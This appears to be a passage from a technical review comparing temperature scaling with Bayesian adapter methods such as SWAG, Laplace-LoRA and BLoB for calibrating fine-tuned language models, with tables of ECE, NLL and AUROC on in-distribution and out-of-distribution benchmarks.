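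Only a few tokens in ordinary text carry an answer or a fact, so the temperature that suits most of the text may not suit those tokens. Part of the improvement came from a different training loss, which pulls the probabilities towards uniform wherever the model is wrong. With the other losses tested, ECE was still 14.9 points or more after adding the extra layer. These results are for chat models, whose post-training is much broader than fine-tuning on one small dataset.

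### Temperature scaling against Laplace-LoRA

Yang and colleagues compared temperature scaling with Laplace-LoRA on Llama 2 7B. They used the same held-out fifth of each dataset to fit the temperature and to tune Laplace-LoRA's prior. The table gives ECE followed by NLL.

| Dataset | Ordinary adapter | Temperature scaling | Full Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande S | 30.8 / 2.75 | 12.8 / 0.68 | 7.8 / 0.66 |
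| ARC-Challenge | 26.1 / 1.64 | 4.6 / 0.90 | 7.5 / 0.86 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.9 / 0.54 | 4.7 / 0.43 | 3.4 / 0.41 |
| Winogrande M | 24.9 / 2.43 | 6.3 / 0.58 | 4.8 / 0.55 |
| OpenBookQA | 9.8 / 0.71 | 7.2 / 0.67 | 3.5 / 0.62 |
| BoolQ | 7.4 / 0.43 | 2.5 / 0.35 | 1.9 / 0.34 |

Averaged over the six datasets, temperature scaling lowers ECE from 18.0 to 6.4 points and Laplace-LoRA lowers it to 4.8. Temperature scaling also achieves about 97% of Laplace-LoRA's reduction in NLL. Laplace-LoRA has the lower NLL on every dataset, but never by more than 0.05. Temperature scaling has the lower ECE on ARC-Challenge, but the difference is too small to mean much with only 299 test questions. Laplace-LoRA's five-point advantage in ECE on Winogrande S is more substantial.

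On the four datasets other than Winogrande, temperature scaling gives an NLL 0.06 to 0.15 lower than assigning every answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy. The original logits therefore contained useful information about which answers were right, and dividing them by one number preserved it. On Winogrande M, the two methods have the same NLL. On Winogrande S, constant confidence has an NLL of 0.63, which is better than both temperature scaling (0.68) and Laplace-LoRA (0.66).

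### The price of holding out data

Training on less data seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly. Llama 2's mean accuracy over the six datasets was 76.1% when it trained on all the data and 75.7% when it trained on four fifths of it. The comparison is rough because the first figure was measured after a fixed 5,000 steps and the second at the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy.

The 128 questions held out from Winogrande S are also enough to fit a single temperature reasonably well. If the logit gap were the same on every question, the fitted confidence would have a standard error of about 4 points, which is small compared with 31 points of overconfidence. With only 160 labelled examples, holding out a fifth would leave 32 questions for fitting the temperature, and the standard error would be 8 points.

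Cross-validation would use the data more fully. One could split 640 examples into five parts, train five adapters on four parts each, and collect each adapter's logits on the part it had not seen. One could then fit the temperature on all 640 examples, with a standard error of about 2 points. But this takes five training runs, as many as an ensemble of five, and the temperature might not quite suit a final adapter trained on the whole dataset.

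Laplace-LoRA can avoid holding out data by tuning its prior on the training set. In the original experiments on Winogrande S, this worked better than either method in the table, but other groups' reruns were less successful. SWAG can also run without held-out data, but the user must then guess its scale and learning rate.

### Bayesian Adaptation Gym

Samplawski and colleagues' benchmark, Bayesian Adaptation Gym, compares temperature scaling with six other methods under the same training setup: Laplace-LoRA, BLoB, ScalaBL, Training-Free Bayesianization, Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles of ten adapters. The text models are from the Qwen3 family and have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each adapter has rank 8 and trains for 5,000 steps with a batch size of four, and results are averaged over four random seeds. The benchmark does not test SWAG, so its evidence about SWAG is only indirect.

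The next table gives ECE followed by NLL for temperature scaling and BLoB, which learns a Gaussian over half of the adapter during training.

| Qwen3 size | OpenBookQA: ordinary | temperature | BLoB | ARC-Challenge: ordinary | temperature | BLoB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 20.9 / 1.21 | 5.6 / 0.78 | 5.2 / 0.74 | 36.3 / 3.96 | 8.4 / 1.06 | 4.5 / 0.90 |
| 1.7B | 10.5 / 0.64 | 4.2 / 0.51 | 4.6 / 0.51 | 20.0 / 1.97 | 6.4 / 0.66 | 7.2 / 0.63 |
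| 4B | 7.3 / 0.61 | 3.9 / 0.29 | 3.4 / 0.29 | 10.0 / 1.00 | 2.6 / 0.37 | 3.1 / 0.35 |
| 8B | 5.6 / 0.35 | 3.3 / 0.22 | 3.3 / 0.22 | 7.9 / 0.83 | 2.8 / 0.28 | 3.0 / 0.26 |
| 14B | 4.6 / 0.28 | 3.1 / 0.16 | 2.5 / 0.16 | 5.7 / 0.54 | 1.9 / 0.22 | 3.4 / 0.26 |

BLoB and temperature scaling are practically tied on OpenBookQA at every model size. On ARC-Challenge, BLoB is clearly better for the smallest model and temperature scaling for the largest. Temperature scaling had one advantage, because it used labelled questions that BLoB did not. There were 500 of these on OpenBookQA and 299 on ARC-Challenge, where the training set has only 1,119 questions.

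Laplace-LoRA was poorly calibrated on the larger models. On ARC-Easy, its ECE rose from 5.0 points with the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 40.8 with the 14-billion-parameter one. The 14-billion-parameter model answered 97% of the questions correctly, so it must have been severely underconfident.

Samplawski and colleagues say the results are close because fine-tuning hardly improves accuracy on several standard test sets. They therefore added tasks with more to learn. In Circuit Logic, the model works out the output of a Boolean circuit drawn in text characters. SLAKE contains yes-or-no questions about medical scans, and in SymbolicRegressionQA the model identifies which equation produced a plotted curve. They also included MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams. The figures below are for 8-billion-parameter models, before and after ordinary fine-tuning.

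| Task | Training examples | Accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande S | 640 | 51.1% → 76.0% | 1.66 → 2.61 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 91.2% → 91.8% | 0.95 → 0.83 |
| MathVerse | 1,465 | 50.2% → 51.3% | 1.75 → 4.76 |
| SLAKE | 1,681 | 78.9% → 89.2% | 0.78 → 0.98 |
| Circuit Logic | 10,000 | 38.7% → 84.2% | 2.01 → 0.29 |
| SymbolicRegressionQA | 10,000 | 67.3% → 96.6% | 1.92 → 0.09 |

On three of the four tasks with fewer than 2,000 examples, fine-tuning made the NLL worse even though accuracy rose. On both tasks with 10,000 examples, it made the NLL much better.

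Temperature scaling does well both where fine-tuning helps and where it barely helps, so headroom does not fully explain why it competes so well. On SLAKE, where fine-tuning helped, it lowered ECE from 10.0 to 3.2 points, compared with 4.9 for BLoB and 3.7 for ScalaBL. On MathVerse, where fine-tuning taught the model almost nothing, it lowered ECE from 43.9 to 9.7 points, compared with 17.1 for BLoB and 15.3 for ScalaBL. A more likely reason is that most of the excess confidence on familiar kinds of question comes from logits that are too large everywhere, which can be corrected by dividing them all by a single temperature.

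### Do Bayesian gains shrink as the dataset grows?

Samplawski and colleagues also trained on four sizes of Winogrande. The table shows ECE and NLL for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Training examples | Passes | Ordinary | Temperature | BLoB | ScalaBL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 125 | 26.4 / 3.03 | 13.2 / 0.64 | 12.6 / 0.72 | 15.2 / 0.80 |
| 640 | 31 | 22.7 / 2.61 | 12.6 / 0.58 | 10.8 / 0.61 | 12.5 / 0.65 |
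| 2,558 | 8 | 17.0 / 1.42 | 10.3 / 0.52 | 6.6 / 0.44 | 4.1 / 0.44 |
| 10,234 | 2 | 5.3 / 0.36 | 5.8 / 0.37 | 3.5 / 0.36 | 2.3 / 0.39 |

With 160 training examples, BLoB has half the ECE of the ordinary adapter and a quarter of its NLL. With 10,234 examples, the methods are nearly equal. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that Bayesian adapters are most useful with small training sets.

That conclusion needs two qualifications. First, every run has 5,000 steps, so the smallest dataset gets about 60 times as many passes as the largest. The gains may disappear at 10,234 examples because two passes leave the ordinary adapter with little overconfidence to correct. Training on the same examples for 30 passes might make it much more overconfident. Second, the Bayesian adapters' advantage is over an uncorrected adapter, not over temperature scaling. At 160 and 640 examples, temperature scaling has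 a lower NLL than BLoB but a slightly higher ECE. BLoB's clearest lead over temperature scaling is at 2,558 examples.

For Winogrande, Samplawski and colleagues fitted the temperature on 30,164 questions that appear only in the dataset's largest training set. This gave temperature scaling an unrealistic advantage when the model was trained on 640 examples, because anyone with that many more labelled questions would train on them. Oddly, temperature scaling still made the NLL worse at all five model sizes with 10,234 training examples.

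Temperature scaling raised the smallest model's NLL from 0.70 to 0.75. A temperature above 1 could not have raised it past 0.70, because it moves the predictions towards a coin flip, which has an NLL of 0.69. The fitted temperature must therefore have been below 1, which made the model more confident. Presumably the model was right more often on the held-out questions than on the test questions. If so, the fitted temperatures were too low throughout, and held-out questions that matched the test set would have given better results. The same mismatch might explain some of the 12.8 points that remained on Winogrande S after temperature scaling in the Llama 2 experiment, where the held-out questions also came from the training split.

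Some of the low ECEs on small models reflect guessing rather than useful predictions. After training on 640 examples, the 0.6-billion-parameter model with BLoB had an ECE of 1.6 points, compared with 40.1 for the ordinary adapter. But its accuracy was 50.1%, compared with 57.4% for the ordinary adapter. Its NLL was 0.69, so it was guessing and giving each option about half the probability.

### The Jagiellonian data-reduction experiment

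Marszałek and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They cut the training sets for RoBERTa-large by up to 90% and compared ordinary adapters with versions that used SWAG. Accuracy fell by similar amounts for all of them, and they concluded that Bayesian learning did not make the models more robust to having less data. Dubovik and colleagues, from the same group, later reported the same.

| | Bayesian Adaptation Gym | Jagiellonian experiment |
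|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | RoBERTa-large, 355 million |
| Task | Winogrande | GLUE text classification |
| Smallest training set | 160 examples | a tenth of the full set, or about 370 for MRPC |
| Training length | fixed number of steps | fixed number of passes before SWAG starts |
| Bayesian methods | BLoB, ScalaBL, Laplace-LoRA and others, without SWAG | SWAG on ordinary and projected adapters |
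| Basis for the conclusion | ECE, NLL and Brier score | accuracy |

The two findings are compatible because they concern different measures. The Jagiellonian papers also plot ECE and NLL for the reduced datasets, but the reason they give for their finding is that the methods lost accuracy alike. Accuracy also differs little in the Qwen3 experiment. With 160 examples, the 8-billion-parameter model answered 71.7% of questions correctly with an ordinary adapter, 73.9% with BLoB and 71.2% with Laplace-LoRA. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, though, BLoB was 5 points less accurate than the ordinary adapter. Bayesian averaging mainly changes confidence, so there is little reason to expect it to make up for missing training data.

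The training schedules also have opposite effects on overconfidence as the dataset shrinks. In the Qwen3 runs, a smaller dataset gets more passes, so the logits have more time to grow. If Marszałek and colleagues kept their usual 10 or 25 passes, a tenth of the data meant a tenth of the training steps, which leaves less time for overconfidence to develop.

It would also affect SWAG directly. SWAG takes one snapshot per pass, so a tenth of the data means a tenth as many steps between snapshots. Unless the weights have already settled, the snapshots will be closer together and the Gaussian narrower, although fewer examples should make the posterior wider. Testing this would require measuring SWAG's calibration at several dataset sizes, once holding the number of steps constant and once the number of passes.

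### Choosing which examples to label

Temperature scaling is poorly suited to active learning, which uses a model's uncertainty to choose which examples people should label next, so that the model performs well with few labels. Samplawski and colleagues tried active learning on SymbolicRegressionQA with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that accepts images. They began with ten labelled questions, trained a new adapter for 1,000 steps, scored 1,000 randomly drawn unlabelled questions, and added the ten with the highest scores to the training set. They then repeated the process.

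The score was the entropy of the prediction for single adapters, and the mutual information between the answer and the weights for Bayesian methods. Mutual information is high where the sampled adapters disagree, so it is zero for a single adapter at any temperature. Changing the temperature also does not change the order in which entropy ranks two-option questions.

All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA had a lower NLL than the single adapters as the training set grew. ScalaBL did especially well, followed by ensembles and Training-Free Bayesianization, while BLoB did only about as well as Monte Carlo dropout. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that Laplace-LoRA estimates the curvature poorly from so few examples.

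Better choices of question may not be the cause, however. In the first round, 1,000 steps of four examples are 400 passes over ten questions, and an ordinary adapter trained that way will have a high NLL whichever questions it trains on. Training each method on randomly chosen questions as well would show how much the selection contributes. SWAG's sampled adapters could supply the same mutual-information score, and a small, growing training set would be a good test of whether they disagree most on the questions that are most useful to add.

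### Computation at prediction time

Temperature scaling adds one division per logit. In Bayesian Adaptation Gym, each sampling method ran the whole network ten times per question. These methods were all much slower than a single adapter, and their speeds did not differ much. Their peak memory was about the same as a single adapter's because the samples ran one after another. Laplace-LoRA was also slower than a single adapter, and its memory use grew far faster with model size. Training was quick by comparison, and a typical run took roughly 5 to 20 minutes.

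Fitting a temperature on 128 held-out questions takes 128 passes through the model, once. SWAG with 15 sampled adapters adds 14 passes to every question it answers, so by the tenth question it has used more extra computation than fitting the temperature. Sampling only the adapter on the output layer would avoid most of this extra computation, because the rest of the network would run once per question, but it would miss any disagreement between samples that arises in the earlier layers.

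## Behaviour on data unlike the training set

A deployed model will sometimes get questions that differ in kind from its fine-tuning data, known as out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Bayesian averaging should help most on these, because adapters that agree on familiar questions may disagree on unfamiliar ones. In the published tests, SWAG makes Llama 2 more accurate on OOD questions. But a single SWAG run leaves the model more overconfident on them than ordinary fine-tuning does, and worse at telling unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. MultiSWAG is about as well calibrated as the ordinary adapter.

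### Accuracy, calibration and recognition

Staying accurate and staying calibrated are separate abilities, since a model that only guesses can still be perfectly calibrated. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a third ability, which requires a score that is higher for them than for familiar inputs.

The usual score is predictive entropy, computed from the averaged probabilities $p_k$:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

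Predictive entropy is zero when the model is certain and largest when all options are equally likely, at 0.69 nats for two options and 1.39 for four. With several sampled adapters, it is the sum of an aleatoric part, which is the average entropy of their separate predictions, and an epistemic part, which comes from their disagreement.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates the two groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5, familiar inputs tend to score higher. Here are invented entropies for two models:

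| | Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | Pairs in the right order | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 | 0.03, 0.04, 0.08 | 7 of 9 | 0.78 |
| Model B | 0.35, 0.45, 0.50 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.48 | 3 of 9 | 0.33 |

Model B is far less certain than Model A about the unfamiliar inputs, but it is worse at detecting them as measured by AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

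### SWAG on science, law and computing questions

Onal and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on OpenBookQA and tested it on ARC, which also consists of school science questions, and on MMLU exam questions in law and computer science. Each cell gives accuracy, ECE and NLL.

| Method | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | Law | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 60.2% / 4.9 / 0.96 | 50.7% / 10.9 / 1.15 | 34.4% / 15.2 / 1.40 | 42.8% / 11.4 / 1.29 |
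| Ensemble of five | 60.6% / 4.9 / 0.96 | 50.4% / 11.5 / 1.15 | 34.0% / 15.8 / 1.40 | 43.4% / 12.4 / 1.29 |
| SWA | 66.5% / 19.6 / 1.43 | 56.0% / 27.8 / 1.84 | 40.4% / 33.1 / 2.39 | 46.2% / 35.3 / 2.56 |
| SWAG | 64.6% / 7.4 / 1.02 | 53.5% / 15.5 / 1.28 | 40.1% / 20.1 / 1.64 | 44.1% / 20.7 / 1.60 |
| MultiSWA | 68.4% / 10.2 / 1.00 | 58.1% / 16.8 / 1.24 | 42.4% / 22.3 / 1.71 | 47.9% / 23.3 / 1.69 |
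| MultiSWAG | 67.4% / 3.8 / 0.86 | 56.8% / 8.2 / 1.05 | 42.5% / 13.9 / 1.42 | 46.1% / 15.4 / 1.37 |

All four methods that average weights are more accurate than the point estimate on every test. On law, MultiSWAG answers 42.5% of questions correctly, compared with 34.4% for the point estimate. The Gaussian doesn't contribute to this gain, since MultiSWA does just as well without it. The gain must come from the averaged weights or from the extra training that produced them.

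Single-run SWAG has higher ECE and NLL than the point estimate on all four tests, although its ECE on OpenBookQA was about half the point estimate's. This is because SWAG's confidence falls less when the subject changes. Mean confidence, again estimated as accuracy plus ECE, is about 87% for both models on OpenBookQA. On law, it falls to about 50% for the point estimate but only to about 60% for SWAG, while their accuracy falls by similar amounts.

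MultiSWAG's ECE is lower than the point estimate's on three of the tests and higher on computer science. Its NLL is lower on the two ARC sets and slightly higher on the two MMLU subjects. Even on law, where its ECE is lower, its probabilities are of little use, because giving every option 25% would score an NLL of 1.39, better than any method in the table. MultiSWAG's extra correct answers therefore do not make up for its confidence in the wrong ones.

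Onal and colleagues write in their abstract that the method "exhibits greater robustness against distribution shift", but this is true only of accuracy. In their discussion, they report that on unfamiliar data SWA, SWAG and MultiSWA are generally worse calibrated than the baselines, that MultiSWAG is about level with them, and that the evidence shows no clear trend.

### Detecting the change of dataset

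The same experiment measured how well entropy separates each unfamiliar dataset from OpenBookQA. The table gives AUROC.

| Method and score | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | Law | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate, entropy | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Ensemble of five, entropy | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| SWA, entropy | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| SWAG, entropy | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
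| SWAG, average entropy | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| MultiSWAG, entropy | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

Ordinary ensembles best detect data unlike the training set on three of the four datasets, and the point estimate does best on the fourth, computer science. SWAG does worse than the point estimate on all four. SWA scores almost the same as SWAG, so the drop in performance comes from averaging the weights, and sampling around the average does not fix it.

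SWAG detects unfamiliar questions slightly better with average entropy than with the full entropy. Average entropy leaves out the disagreement between sampled adapters, so this disagreement, the part a Bayesian method adds, makes detection worse here. If the SWAG Gaussian captured the uncertainty that the training data leave, the sampled adapters should disagree most on the law questions.

The ensemble's lead is hard to explain, however. Its accuracy, NLL and Brier score are almost identical to the point estimate's on both OpenBookQA and ARC-Easy, so its five adapters must make nearly the same predictions. Averaging them should hardly change their entropy, yet AUROC on ARC-Easy rises from 0.78 to 0.94. MultiSWA and MultiSWAG show similar gains over their single-run versions. The evaluation may have treated single models and groups of models differently, so the ranking of ensembles above single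 adapters is tentative until someone repeats the test.

### How SWAG can raise entropy and still detect worse

Dubovik and colleagues found a clearer failure with RoBERTa-large. They fine-tuned the model on CoLA to judge whether sentences are grammatical, then gave it text from MRPC, which contains pairs of news sentences, and SST-2, which contains film reviews. The labels in those datasets are for other tasks, so the experiment tests only whether the model recognises that the text is unlike its training data. Each cell gives the MRPC result followed by the SST-2 result.

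| Adapter | Mean entropy on unfamiliar text | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02, 0.05 | 0.67, 0.75 |
| Ordinary, with SWAG | 0.36, 0.43 | 0.44, 0.48 |
| Projected | 0.12, 0.23 | 0.70, 0.84 |
| Projected, with SWAG | 0.35, 0.42 | 0.73, 0.74 |

On a two-option question, an entropy of 0.02 corresponds to about 99.7% confidence, and 0.36 to about 88%. SWAG on ordinary adapters therefore removes the model's near-certainty about text it was never trained to judge, but it also lowers AUROC to chance or slightly below.

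Both results hold because SWAG raised entropy just as much on the familiar CoLA sentences, as with Model B in the invented example. The paper's Wasserstein-1 distances allow a rough check, since the distance between two sets of entropies is at least as large as the difference between their means. With SWAG, the distance from CoLA is 0.05 for MRPC and 0.02 for SST-2, which puts the mean entropy on CoLA at about 0.41. The model was about as unsure of the familiar sentences as of film reviews (SST-2), and a little less sure of them than of news (MRPC).

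That increase improved calibration on CoLA, but lowering confidence on all inputs does not help separate one kind of text from another, and it can disrupt any ordering of the inputs by their original entropy.

A value below 0.5 can also be reasonable, because a model that is good at judging grammar may well find news sentences easier than those in CoLA. Published news sentences are nearly all grammatical, while CoLA contains many borderline examples that linguists constructed.

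The epistemic part of SWAG's uncertainty alone gave an AUROC of 0.43 on MRPC and 0.45 on SST-2, so disagreement between its samples was no better a signal. Dubovik and colleagues credit good detection to both Bayesian learning and training in a projected subspace, but their figures give more support to the projected subspace. Adding SWAG to the projected adapter raised AUROC by 0.03 on MRPC and lowered it by 0.10 on SST-2, and most of the remaining separation came from the aleatoric part.

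Single-run SWAG on ordinary adapters detected unfamiliar data worse than the point estimate in all six comparisons across the two studies. This is probably because the answers to unfamiliar questions depend on directions in weight space that the training examples barely constrain, and SWAG's Gaussian is too narrow in those directions.

### Laplace-LoRA and the problem of different baselines

Laplace-LoRA widens its Gaussian in those directions, so it should do better. Yang and colleagues tested it on Llama 2 7B after 5,000 fine-tuning steps on OpenBookQA, adding engineering and health to the MMLU subjects. The cells after the first column of figures give ECE and NLL.

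| Test data | Accuracy, ordinary adapter | Ordinary adapter | Ensemble of three | Full Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 77.7% | 15.8 / 1.04 | 13.4 / 0.91 | 6.2 / 0.70 |
| ARC-Challenge | 67.9% | 22.2 / 1.30 | 18.5 / 1.15 | 8.8 / 0.90 |
| Computer science | 42.0% | 34.2 / 1.90 | 30.4 / 1.74 | 15.8 / 1.35 |
| Engineering | 41.2% | 38.4 / 2.19 | 31.7 / 1.95 | 25.5 / 1.58 |
| Health | 48.3% | 34.2 / 2.09 | 31.0 / 1.95 | 17.9 / 1.50 |
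| Law | 37.4% | 35.2 / 2.12 | 32.7 / 2.04 | 24.7 / 1.74 |

Laplace-LoRA lowers ECE on every test, by about 10 points on law and 18 on computer science, but the model is still much too confident. On engineering, health and law, its NLL is worse than the 1.39 it would get by assigning each option a probability of 25%.

Much of Laplace-LoRA's correction applies whether or not the subject is familiar. It lowers estimated mean confidence by about 10 points both on OpenBookQA, which is familiar (from 95% to 85%), and on law, which is not (from 73% to 62%). The drop is about 15 points on the other three MMLU subjects, which suggests some response to the change of subject, though far too little. The reported standard deviation of every Laplace figure on unfamiliar data is exactly zero, so these results seem to come from a single run.

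The paper's table of shift results also contains a copying error. For the ensemble on OpenBookQA, it lists an accuracy of 68.0%, an ECE of 24.7 points and an NLL of 2.46. Those are the ensemble's results on the small Winogrande set, and the correct OpenBookQA figures are 79.3%, 13.3 and 0.87. The error distorts any measurement of how much the ensemble deteriorates, because it makes the ensemble look better calibrated on ARC than on OpenBookQA, the task it was trained for.

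The larger obstacle is that the two Llama 2 studies start from very different adapters. Their point estimates are almost equally accurate on OpenBookQA, at 77.9% and 78.7%, but on ARC-Easy, Onal and colleagues' adapter scores 60.2% and Yang and colleagues' scores 77.7%. Both datasets consist of science questions, so longer training is unlikely to explain a gap of 17.5 points on ARC-Easy and almost none on OpenBookQA. A difference in prompts, or in how the code scores the options, is a more plausible cause.

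On law the difference is reversed. The uncorrected adapter in the SWAG study has an ECE of 15.2 points, lower than the 24.7 points that remained after Laplace-LoRA in the other study. Onal and colleagues copied the Laplace figures and observed that Laplace is more accurate on ARC, while SWAG-based methods are marginally more accurate on MMLU. The ordinary adapter already had most of Laplace's lead on ARC, and Laplace added only about one percentage point. Neither paper can show which method works better on unfamiliar questions.

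### Newer models and methods

Samplawski and colleagues give a better-controlled comparison, but it does not include SWAG. They trained Qwen3 models on OpenBookQA and tested them on five MMLU subjects (biology, computer science, chemistry, mathematics and physics), using a version of MMLU with known mistakes corrected. The figures here are ECE and NLL averaged over the five subjects.

| Qwen3 size | Ordinary adapter | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten | BLoB | ScalaBL |
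|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 30.6 / 1.72 | 14.2 / 1.26 | 26.0 / 1.55 | 13.7 / 1.25 | 14.8 / 1.25 |
| 1.7B | 23.7 / 1.38 | 13.9 / 1.14 | 23.3 / 1.36 | 16.7 / 1.15 | 14.3 / 1.12 |
| 4B | 25.7 / 1.60 | 11.6 / 0.81 | 23.2 / 1.30 | 14.8 / 0.90 | 11.6 / 0.83 |
| 8B | 21.8 / 1.24 | 12.6 / 0.77 | 19.2 / 1.08 | 14.9 / 0.89 | 14.1 / 0.80 |
| 14B | 20.8 / 1.25 | 10.9 / 0.65 | 12.8 / 0.68 | 17.1 / 0.89 | 12.8 / 0.70 |

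Temperature scaling has the lowest NLL for the three largest models, even though its single temperature was fitted on OpenBookQA questions and does not change with the subject. This counts against the argument that Bayesian adapters are worth their extra computation because they handle unfamiliar data. The explanation may be that the logit gaps already shrink on harder subjects, and the main problem is that they are all too large.

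Temperature scaling does not solve the problem either. Its ECE was 3 to 6 points on OpenBookQA and two to four times as high on the MMLU subjects.

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 with Llama 3.1 8B. They compared their DALorRA, which randomly switches adapter components on and off, with other methods, including the non-Bayesian SoRA. SoRA trains a gate for each component and penalises the gates so that many close. The table gives ECE and NLL after training on OpenBookQA.

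| Method | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | College chemistry | College physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 10.8 / 0.72 | 14.5 / 1.07 | 32.5 / 1.91 | 38.4 / 2.25 |
| SoRA | 8.3 / 0.58 | 7.4 / 0.79 | 13.9 / 1.16 | 16.2 / 1.31 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 7.8 / 1.11 | 7.8 / 1.17 | 14.5 / 1.27 | 13.2 / 1.28 |
| BLoB | 5.1 / 0.46 | 7.0 / 0.61 | 14.8 / 1.23 | 12.3 / 1.28 |
| C-LoRA | 5.6 / 0.48 | 7.1 / 0.55 | 26.5 / 1.66 | 30.3 / 1.88 |
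| DALorRA | 3.8 / 0.40 | 6.2 / 0.54 | 14.6 / 1.25 | 15.5 / 1.25 |

DALorRA has the lowest ECE and NLL on the two ARC sets. On MMLU chemistry and physics, it is one of several methods with similar results. Each of those subjects has only about a hundred questions, so a gap of two or three points does not show which method is better.

C-LoRA is the only method here whose noise depends on the question, a design meant to make the model less confident on unusual inputs. Yet on college chemistry and physics it reduced the ordinary adapter's ECE by less than a quarter, while BLoB, which uses the same distribution for every question, reduced it by more than half. The small network that sets C-LoRA's noise is trained only on OpenBookQA, so it is never trained to adjust the noise for physics exams.

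### Are exam subjects unfamiliar to a pretrained model?

The experiments treat MMLU as unfamiliar because its exam questions differ from the elementary science questions in OpenBookQA. But pretraining covers subjects such as law and biology extensively, and the questions keep the same four-option format. Samplawski and colleagues therefore consider MMLU a poor test, since the result depends mostly on what the model learned in pretraining. Their results support this. After the same fine-tuning on OpenBookQA, accuracy on biology was 49% for the smallest Qwen3 model and 88% for the largest.

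This also limits how useful a high AUROC is. A perfect detector of MMLU's biology questions would flag all of them, even though the largest model answers seven in eight correctly. Someone deciding which answers to check needs a score that separates right answers from wrong ones, rather than OpenBookQA from MMLU. Entropy may separate the two datasets partly because exam questions are harder, without detecting that the subject is new. Disagreement between sampled adapters also cannot reveal gaps in what the frozen weights encode about law, because every adapter shares those weights.

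In one experiment, Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the medical scans in SLAKE, then added random noise to the test images. The noise had a standard deviation of up to 128 on a 0–255 brightness scale. Accuracy and NLL got worse for every method as the noise increased.

At the strongest noise, ordinary adapters still gave their wrong answers with low entropy. BLoB, ScalaBL, Laplace-LoRA, Training-Free Bayesianization and temperature scaling gave theirs with much higher entropy, which is a benefit if a doctor might act on the answer. But the measure covers only wrong answers on noisy images, so a method with high entropy on every input would also score well, as SWAG's high entropies on RoBERTa illustrate.

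Another experiment changed the notation in the Circuit Logic task, where the prompt can present the same circuit as either a diagram or an equivalent formula. The table gives accuracy, ECE and NLL for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Method | Trained on diagrams, tested on formulas | Trained on formulas, tested on diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 83.1% / 9.2 / 0.40 | 62.5% / 12.6 / 0.62 |
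| Temperature scaling | 83.1% / 8.7 / 0.39 | 62.5% / 12.3 / 0.62 |
| Ensemble of ten | 83.0% / 9.5 / 0.38 | 61.9% / 13.5 / 0.62 |
| BLoB | 82.9% / 8.6 / 0.38 | 63.2% / 7.9 / 0.64 |
| Training-Free Bayesianization | 76.1% / 10.2 / 0.54 | 60.2% / 3.3 / 0.67 |

The ordinary adapter is about 84% accurate on its training notation, with an ECE of 2 to 3 points. Adapters trained on diagrams are almost as accurate on formulas, but less well calibrated. When adapters are trained on formulas and tested on diagrams, accuracy falls by 22 points for the ordinary adapter and by similar amounts for the others. Diagrams really are unfamiliar to these adapters, and temperature scaling fitted on formulas barely helps.

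BLoB and Training-Free Bayesianization have a much lower ECE on the diagrams than the ordinary adapter, but slightly worse NLLs. Training-Free Bayesianization's NLL of 0.67 is close to the 0.69 it would get by giving each answer a probability of 50%, so its good calibration comes mostly from giving both answers nearly equal probability.
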